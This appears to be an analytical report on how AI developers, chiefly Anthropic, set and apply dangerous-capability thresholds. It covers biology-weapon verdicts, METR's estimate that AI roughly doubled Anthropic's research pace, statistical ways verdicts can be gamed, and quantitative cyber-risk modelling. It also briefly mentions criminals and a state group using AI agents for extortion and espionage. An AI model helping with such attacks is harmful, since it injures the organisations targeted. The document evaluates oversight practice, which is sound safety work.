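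The CB-1 results don't establish whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the threshold. One of its virology scores is only 0.01 above the cutoff, and its score on the screening test is far below the cutoff for that test. It scored well above the experts' average on the image questions, but small differences on that test mean little. When Anthropic updated the test's software, Opus 5 went from three points ahead of Mythos 5 to four points behind. Anthropic concluded only that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" CB-1. It applied the CB-1 safeguards because the model was generally more capable than earlier models that already had them.

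For CB-2, the model scored above the level that Anthropic considers notable on both automated tests, yet the verdict was "not crossed". Anthropic regards these tests as early indicators. A model that could do real harm would need the abilities they measure, but it would need others too. Anthropic based its verdict mainly on the findings of people who had worked with the model. They found that it rarely had new ideas, made overoptimistic plans, sometimes misrepresented published findings, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. No expert gave it the top rating of 4, which means help comparable to a world-leading specialist's.

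This is a better argument than failing to find the ability, because Anthropic identified what the model lacked and explained why it mattered. But it rests on a few people who didn't all agree. Two of the three chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero. Anthropic also suspects that the version used in these sessions, which had its safety training removed, showed some of the weaknesses more strongly than the final model, and says this modestly reduces its confidence.

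One exercise tested the CB-2 question almost directly. Five biologists, some specialists and some generalists, each worked with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists still had a slight edge, partly because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed. The result makes the CB-2 threshold look fairly close, but it doesn't show that the model had crossed it, because there were only five teams and the task was defensive.

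Later in September, Anthropic reached the same two verdicts for Claude Opus 5.5 because the model performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 on questions of novel weapons and experts found the same kinds of weakness (Anthropic, 2026). For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, Anthropic ran only automated tests in this area, reasoning that Haiku 5.5 could not have crossed CB-2 because more capable models had not. That inference saves a lot of work and is sound if the verdicts on the larger models are right, but if one of them is wrong, the verdict on Haiku 5.5 may be too.

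Anthropic nevertheless gave Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 wider safeguards than CB-1 requires, restricting some biology research that could be used for good or harm. Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did not get them. In practice, Anthropic has a level between CB-1 and CB-2. This is sensible for models near a threshold, but the system card gives no cutoff for the level, so outsiders can't predict which models will get the wider safeguards or check that Anthropic applies them consistently.

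### Testing again until the answer suits

Running more tests is reasonable, but a developer can misuse it. A model with a true success rate of 52% has about a 26% chance of scoring below 50% on a single set of 200 tasks. If the developer runs three separate sets and reports only the lowest score, the chance that the reported score is below 50% rises to 60%. A similar bias can arise without any intent to deceive if staff check for faults in the test after every worrying result but accept every reassuring one.

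A safety margin makes it harder to pass a model by repeating the test, but doesn't prevent it. A model exactly at the cutoff has about a 5% chance of being wrongly placed below it in one test, and about a 40% chance of this happening at least once in ten tests. A developer that combines all its results can still make this mistake if it stops testing as soon as they look good. If it checks after 200 tasks and again after 400, the chance of a mistake is about 8%. Requiring 97% confidence at both checks brings that back to about 5%.

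The simplest protection is to decide in advance how many tasks to add and when to stop, then publish every result. If the developer finds a real fault in a test, it should correct the scores of earlier models too. It should look as hard for faults that made the score too low as for faults that made it too high.

### Changing the threshold as a model approaches it

Anthropic has changed the wording of CB-2. An allthings.how account of the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 describes CB-2 as the ability to significantly help moderately resourced teams with expert support make weapons that could do more damage than COVID-19. The current wording requires the model to substitute for scarce experts. A model could significantly help an expert team by saving it a lot of time, without replacing anyone on it.

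The difference between the two definitions matters for models near the threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That sounds a lot like the earlier definition, though the earlier definition also set a minimum level of damage. Outsiders can't tell whether Mythos 5.1 would have received the same verdict under both definitions.

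Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the replacement of scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that one. He expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it is technically below it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about what to release, but objects that commitments are supposed to hold even when a company has talked itself into an exception. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, but wants much stronger reasons for doing so, especially when a decision is pending.

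There is a good case for the new definition. "Significantly help" has no obvious boundary, while experts can at least look for the specific abilities that would let a model replace a specialist. A developer that improves a definition for this reason could give its next few verdicts under both the old and new wording, so that readers can see whether the change altered any outcome.

### Reading "not shown to be over" as "shown to be under"

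A developer that requires proof that a model crossed a threshold will report "not crossed" for every unresolved result, and weaker tests leave more results unresolved. On a test of 20 tasks, a model needs to solve about 14 to confirm a success rate above 50% with 95% confidence. A model with a true rate of 60% would usually fall short. The developer could then publish "not crossed" for a model well above the threshold because the test was too small.

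An article on gentic.news argues similarly that gaps in measurement bias Anthropic's CB-2 verdicts towards "not crossed". It recommends intermediate warning levels, so that uncertainty would lead to more caution. The argument is somewhat persuasive for CB-2, where the verdict is negative despite admitted uncertainty, but less so for CB-1, where Anthropic resolved the uncertainty the other way. The wider safeguards on Mythos 5.1 also reduce the practical consequences of a mistaken CB-2 verdict, but the published verdict can still mislead another company or a government that relies on it without knowing about those safeguards.

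A report can add a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results too close to the threshold to call a pass or a fail. Anthropic gave this verdict to the Mythos 5.1 result on one of its own tests, which covered influence campaigns. It could do the same for a whole threshold and state separately which safeguards it was applying.

Three verdicts would also prevent the opposite mistake of treating a precaution as a finding. The executive summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card says that Anthropic judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities. In the detailed section, Anthropic says that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold and that it has "conservatively" treated earlier models as passing it. Someone who read only the summary would think Anthropic had confirmed that the model passed the threshold. In February, Anthropic wrote that its uncertainty about whether models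 had passed the thresholds had weakened the case for other companies and governments to act.

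## A worked case: had AI doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic?

In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR, which had read a private version of the report, published some of the numbers behind that statement in November, along with its own estimate. Outsiders can seldom compare a developer's verdict with the evidence for it.

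### What counts as crossing the threshold

On 8 July 2026, Anthropic adopted a version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that includes a threshold for automated research. The threshold covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because models are probably strongest there and their effect is easier to assess.

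Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider it met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which is the condition in dispute here. That condition has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The earlier rate means both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
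- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering is a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity.
- Progress seems likely to speed up even more if the trend continues.

The wording leaves a lot to judgement. Anthropic could meet the condition with a forecast alone, because the wording is "observes or expects". "Plausible" sets a low standard of proof for the cause, but Anthropic doesn't say how sure it must be of the doubling itself.

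In its previous risk report, from February, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, and it considered the evidence in the report inadequate.

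### Why doubling productivity is not enough

Anthropic explains in a footnote that doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the baseline pace would in two. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so "effective" compute grows ninefold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold increase in a single year. Anthropic adds that this isn't the same as doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the input doesn't necessarily double the progress.

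Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the difference could be very large. In Anthropic's case, if training compute still grows threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. Algorithms normally improve threefold a year, so researchers must fit three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) into one.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, in which labour and experiment compute are about equally important. Without extra compute, algorithmic progress then grows only with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. If AI multiplies the researchers' labour by k, and algorithms and training compute contribute equally to progress as in Anthropic's example, the overall pace is multiplied by

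(1 + √k) / 2

| Researchers' labour multiplied by | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

So if Anthropic's researchers became twice as productive, the company would progress only about a fifth faster. These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If labour counted for two-thirds of algorithmic progress instead of half, about five times the labour would double the overall pace. Cotra thinks the necessary multiple is now around ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, but she calls this very uncertain.

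Much of the public evidence was about productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer contributed per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. An earlier dispute, in April, concerned a fourfold productivity figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict reading of such a claim, under which Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The author thought a gain that large very unlikely. Under the model in the table, even a fourfold gain would have raised the pace of progress by only half.

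### The August report, in public and in private

In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model "does not cross our threshold for dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". This is a strange claim to make about a single model, since the threshold concerns how fast the company's models improve from one to the next. The claim also doesn't indicate how fast they were improving.

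The risk report of 14 August gave readers more information. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into its production systems, and that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a blog post about the report, notes that Anthropic showed its models' capabilities growing faster than a straight line but maintained that they had not met its definition of a doubling. So Anthropic published some graded evidence, but its conclusion was still a pass-fail verdict, "not yet by a factor of 2".

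The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the details that METR made public in November. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the figures in the private version, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times on one of the company's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

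METR is right about this. At 1.97 times the earlier pace, a year's work falls short of a doubling by about 11 days of progress at the old rate, which is too small a difference for anyone to measure. "Less than two" is also true of 1.1. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Someone who expected that could have read Anthropic's conclusion in August and seen no reason to change their estimate.

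Anthropic has a partial defence, because it believed its estimate was probably too high. "Not yet" was therefore its honest best guess, and the phrase does suggest that a doubling might be near. But Anthropic could have published the estimate, said that it was probably too high, and admitted that the true figure might be above two. Secrecy is a weak reason for leaving these details out, since Anthropic had the right to redact METR's documents in November and the details still appeared.

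METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its "early warning threshold" by then. These conclusions are compatible because research can go twice as fast for months before anyone builds a model that could cause a catastrophe, and the threshold is meant to give warning during those months. If the verdict was wrong, it probably did little to make the July models more dangerous, but the public lost some of that warning.

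The delay also matters more if progress really has doubled. For the 113 days from 15 July to 5 November, outsiders did not know that the July verdict had been so close. At twice the earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in more than seven months.

### New figures in the autumn

Mowshowitz reports that in September Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Unlike the August verdict, this figure excluded a small effect such as 1.2. It set no upper limit, so a speed-up of two was still possible. The system card for a Haiku model had a figure of about 1.7.

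In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his first concern was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. According to Brinsa, he called on the industry to slow down.

Cotra writes that at the beginning of November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files with the US regulator before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the dramatic-acceleration threshold. A potential investor would have learned from the filing that the company was close, which they would not have learned from the July system card alone.

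### What METR measured

METR published its own estimate on 5 November, the same day as its review. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but Brinsa says access exceeded METR's expectations.

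METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free tokens from the company. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Halfway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not reached any conclusion on that question.

The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's composite index of many benchmarks. METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

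If that interval is treated as a rough probability distribution, with half the probability above 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is at least two. A developer that counts the threshold as crossed when its best estimate is two or more would report "not crossed". A developer that has to rule out a doubling before reporting "not crossed" would report "crossed" on the same evidence. Anthropic's policy doesn't say which rule applies.

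The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out uncertainty about the choice of models and the statistical method, either of which can change the estimate by more. When METR varied its assumptions, including how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the data give little reason to prefer 1.9 to a lower or higher figure.

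The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores on its own index may be too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, 1.4 is probably closer to the truth, whereas the second would make the higher figure more plausible.

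| Estimate | Times the earlier pace | Months of old-rate progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator in the private August report | 1.97 | 24 |
| Opus 5.5 system card | 1.5 or more | 18 or more |
| Haiku system card | About 1.7 | 20 |
| METR, main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 | 17 |
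| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 24 |

The figures may not all use the same baseline, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, every single-number estimate from a calculation is below two. Someone applying the threshold mechanically would mark them all "not crossed" and miss that the central estimates range from 1.4 to nearly 2.

Much of the evidence that the acceleration is lasting comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that, from the released models alone, one could argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise improved at the old rate. The unreleased models fit that account badly. METR placed them on the trend by the date when most of Anthropic's employees got access to each one, and adding the recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

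Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The estimate is a judgement based on the index and other evidence, some of which METR could not publish.

The benchmarks cover only well-specified tasks, which someone has already stated clearly and knows how to grade, but a large part of research is choosing which problem to work on next. METR considers the link between these scores and broader ability uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

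### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause of the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR calls this a subjective judgement with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

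In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the faster progress. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa says METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra notes that it fits surprisingly well with the tenfold increase in labour that her model requires to double the pace of progress. But her model is rough, and the polls measure how fast people feel they are working.

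Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI capabilities across the industry and found strong evidence in three of them that progress had accelerated since 2023. The apparent cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Scores for these models had been rising two to three times as fast as those for other models. A new training method can evidently change the trend greatly even if humans do all the research. This is a good reason to ask for direct evidence of AI's contribution before inferring it from a steeper curve.

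The 80% figure also shows that Anthropic's August statement could be true even if the first two parts of its threshold were met. Suppose progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.8 times the earlier rate, so "AI has not made our research twice as fast" would be true. But progress would still have doubled with AI as a substantial cause, which is what those two parts require. With METR's estimate of 1.9 for the overall pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

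### Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold

Cotra thinks AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted material. She compares METR's findings with the policy and concludes that progress has been about twice as fast and that AI is probably most of the reason it remains that fast. She considers the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years.

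The other two parts of the condition support her reading better than the doubling does. A guess of 80% is more than enough to make it "plausible" that AI is a substantial cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers told METR about early signs that it might soon.

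The case for the doubling has a weak baseline. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the *fastest* extended stretch before AI contributed significantly. Brinsa mentions that a relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later rise look larger than it was. If the fastest stretch was 20% quicker than METR's baseline, for example, then under the policy's definition an estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6, and even METR's "about twice" would fall to 1.7. Readers can't make this correction without knowing Anthropic's fastest earlier rate.

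The word "expects" supports Cotra's argument. A company that thinks it may imminently meet the threshold is close to expecting a doubled rate, and under the policy an expectation is enough. Anthropic could reply that "may" expresses a possibility rather than a forecast. Its investors might reasonably want to know how likely it thinks it is to cross the threshold, which they can't learn from either "may" or "not crossed".

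Anthropic accepted much of METR's assessment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said he had reached many of the same conclusions himself. In a post that Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that the size of the effect was hard to determine. He didn't say in these remarks whether the company had crossed its threshold.

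METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

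Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could worsen the danger the threshold is meant to warn about. But the redactions leave the public with a graded estimate that is nearly as hard to verify as a pass-fail verdict. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. It also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions. Readers can still see where they are taking METR's word, because it gives a range of estimates and describes what it had to leave out.

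The full evidence might not have settled the question either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about what it meant. Later in November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next set of results on the abilities that matter for AI research, but those tests cover public models, so they can't show what happened after October 2025 to the unreleased models that the estimate of 1.9 partly depends on.

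## Turning a score into a risk estimate

A doubled pace of research or a high score on a hacking test is a warning, but neither measures how much harm to expect. To estimate that, a developer needs a risk model, which divides an imagined attack into steps, from the first attempt to the damage, and assigns a number to each. Most of these models calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm per success.

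### A three-stage example

Suppose a developer worries that criminals will use its model to attack companies. It first describes one scenario in detail, including who attacks whom and how. In this invented scenario, criminals make 100 attempts a year, and each success does $100 million of damage. To succeed, they must break into a network, spread to its critical systems and finish the attack before anyone stops them.

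The developer then estimates how often attackers get through each stage without AI, given that they got through the stages before it. If the answers are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected harm is

100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × $100 million = $100 million a year

Next, the developer needs to relate its test score to the chance of success at each stage. Suppose experts judge that a model scoring 46% on the test would raise the chance of success at the middle stage from 0.2 to 0.3, and that a model scoring 80% would raise it to 0.6.

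| | Success at the middle stage | Successful attacks a year | Expected harm a year | Verdict with a cutoff of 0.5 on that stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.2 | 1 | $100 million | – |
| Model scoring 46% | 0.3 | 1.5 | $150 million | Not crossed |
| Model scoring 80% | 0.6 | 3 | $300 million | Crossed |

Someone who sees only the verdicts learns about the second increase but not the first. The cutoff corresponds to $250 million a year, so "not crossed" can mean anything from no added harm to nearly $150 million.

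A cutoff on one stage can also miss help that is spread across several. If a model raises the chance of success at every stage by half, to 0.75, 0.3 and 0.15, the expected harm is about $340 million. That is more than the expected harm from the model that crossed the cutoff, even though the middle stage reaches only 0.3. A model could also double the expected harm without improving any stage, by making attacks so cheap that criminals attempt twice as many.

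### Carrying the uncertainty to the end

Every input is uncertain, so the developer should give each one a range. Suppose it is 90% confident that the number of attempts and the harm per success are each within a factor of 3 of its best guess, the first stage within a factor of 1.5, and the other two stages within a factor of 2.

Multiplying all the low ends, and then all the high ends, gives a range from about $3 million to $8 billion for the model that scored 46%. That range is far too wide, because the result would reach either end only if every guess were wrong in the same direction. The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the results fall between about $23 million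 and $980 million.

The middle result is still $150 million, but the average is about $290 million because the high results lie much further from the middle than the low ones. Expected harm is an average, so a developer that only multiplies its best guesses will report about half the right figure.

Better testing would hardly narrow this range. Even if the developer knew the middle stage's success rate exactly, the 90% range would shrink only from a factor of 6.6 in each direction to 5.7, because most of the uncertainty comes from the number of attempts and the harm per success. But those two inputs are the same with and without the model, so they cancel out when the developer compares the two cases. If the baseline of 0.2 is reliable, the model multiplies the harm by 1.5, with a range of 0.75 to 3. (A figure below 1 would mean that the model hindered the attackers.) This multiple is much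 easier to defend than a dollar figure, as long as AI affects only the middle stage.

### What five experts made of a benchmark

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried estimating success rates from test scores in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Most of them work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. Their scenario was a cybercrime group's attack on a large American company, and they asked about only one stage, creating and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of success at this stage without AI.

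The test was Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. Each exercise has a "first solve time", the time the fastest human team needed. The researchers chose five exercises, with first solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if that were the hardest exercise their AI model could solve.

The researchers invited twenty experts and eleven accepted, but only seven answered every question. The researchers then dropped two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. In a two-hour online workshop, the experts worked in two groups. They had 15 minutes per exercise to read about it and to write down, discuss and revise an estimate. The table shows the final answers for the three hardest exercises.

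| Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% |

No expert gave an answer between 38% and 70% for the hardest exercise, so the average of 58% doesn't reflect any expert's view. Group A thought many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model this good would help them a lot. Group B thought competition exercises are tidy and isolated, while real malware has to handle many connected problems at once. They also thought few criminals would know how to use the model well.

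Murray and colleagues point out that more exercises of the same sort wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the groups agreed about what the model could do and disagreed only about how useful that ability would be to a criminal. Discussion may also have widened the gap between the groups. One member of Group A raised their estimate for the second-hardest exercise from 40% to 55% after talking to two people whose first estimates were 55% and 60%. The organizers had assigned people to groups by employer, and a different mix might have produced a different split.

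Some of the spread in the estimates came from details the question left out. Experts asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI model could solve the exercise reliably or only once. Some also felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty.

### From one stage to nine kinds of attack

Later that year the SaferAI group published a method for the whole calculation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

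1. Choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities in cybersecurity, so the modeller picks a few that are plausible and represent the others.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate all of these without AI from past cases and statistics.
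4. Choose tests that bear on each quantity and that current models haven't saturated.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a model could solve progressively harder tasks.
6. Run a Monte Carlo simulation to combine the answers.

In step 5, each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They discuss their answers and then estimate again. Each run of the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so it never mixes an optimist's answers with a pessimist's. This avoids the problem with the 58% average. If the experts fall into two camps, the results will form two separate groups.

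The group also checked whether experts would notice bad numbers. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This shows that he was paying attention, but not that the other nine were right.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Even one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds.

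In the ransomware scenario, which had estimates from both human and simulated experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounds these gaps, so if two factors are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of eleven. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed more than tenfold.

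In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of October 2025 increased the expected harm. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, they appeared to reduce it. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the reduction came from the shape of their ranges. The method calculates the average of some quantities as

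average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the damage from an attack without AI is most likely $10 million, but could be anywhere from $5 million to $100 million. The average is about $24 million. If a simulated expert keeps $10 million as the most likely damage for attacks with AI but narrows the range to between $5 million and $20 million, the average falls to $11 million. The expected harm drops by more than half, although the expert's best guess hasn't changed.

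Murray and colleagues suggest using their results to compare risks and set priorities, but advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Even the comparisons deserve caution, since eight of the nine scenarios depend on simulated experts. The estimates also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve. They are also out of date, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench, but by July 2026 the best score was about 93%. A mapping based on Cybench now gives nearly the same risk estimate for every leading model.

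### Bayesian networks

Multiplying the stage probabilities gives a wrong estimate if the stages share a cause that the modeller has overlooked. Suppose the 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in the earlier example are averages over all attackers, and a fifth of the attackers are much more skilled than the rest.

| | Share of attackers | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 20% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
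| Unskilled | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 4.4% |

Multiplying the average pass rates for each stage gives a 1% chance of success, but the real chance is 4.4%, so the expected harm is $440 million instead of $100 million. The modeller could get the right figure by asking how often attackers pass each stage *given that they passed the earlier ones*. Those rates are 0.5, 0.28 and 0.31 here. But experts would have to work out in their heads that the attackers who reach the last stage are mostly skilled.

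A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with an arrow from each quantity to those that depend on it and a set of probabilities for each. In the example, attacker skill would have an arrow to every stage. The network can also be used to infer causes from evidence. The chance that the attacker is skilled rises from 20% before an attack to 77% after the attacker has passed two stages.

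In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using these networks to set risk thresholds. They object that many of the industry's thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios. They want quantitative thresholds, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. A network can combine test scores with other evidence, show the uncertainty, and be updated as new information arrives.

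Some of the evidence Jackson and colleagues describe would never show up in a benchmark. In early 2025, a criminal with little technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organizations in a month. By November, a state-sponsored group was using AI to carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Cases like these could change a network's estimates of how much skill an attacker needs and how many attackers there are. The researchers illustrate their approach with phishing and don't propose a definitive threshold.

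The SaferAI models are already simple Bayesian networks, with test scores at the top and the stages below. Their inputs are set as if the tests measured the AI's full ability. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest adding the chance that testers failed to elicit that full ability, and they expect this to matter more than any other quantity. It would affect every stage, and in the first example a 50% increase at every stage more than tripled the harm.

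Networks can require many probabilities, though. A stage that depends on three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Where data are scarce, making the diagram more realistic may only add more guesses.

### Deriving a cyber threshold from expected harm

In their July 2026 paper, Anterola and colleagues used expected harm to compare different companies' thresholds. For cyberattacks, they started from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti's estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate draws on surveys of victims in Britain and the United States and on global security spending. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion, but most victims never report their losses.

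They divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. Ransomware against large companies, for example, got 50,000 attempts a year with a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, or $100 billion in all. They then assumed that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 10% more attempts. For the success rate of these attempts they used 60%, the model's completion rate on AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones". The added harm is

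5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The same calculation for all ten kinds of attack gives the following totals, assuming that anyone can use the model through a public service.

| Capability level | Completed attacks on the range | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 0 of 10 | $49.9 billion |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | $55.9 billion |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | $67.9 billion |

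The total for a model that never completes the range is still nearly three-quarters of the highest total. Most of it comes from phishing, fraud and other simple attacks, for which the success rates are assumptions unrelated to the test. The $18 billion difference between the first row and the last is therefore a better guide than the total to how much a better score matters.

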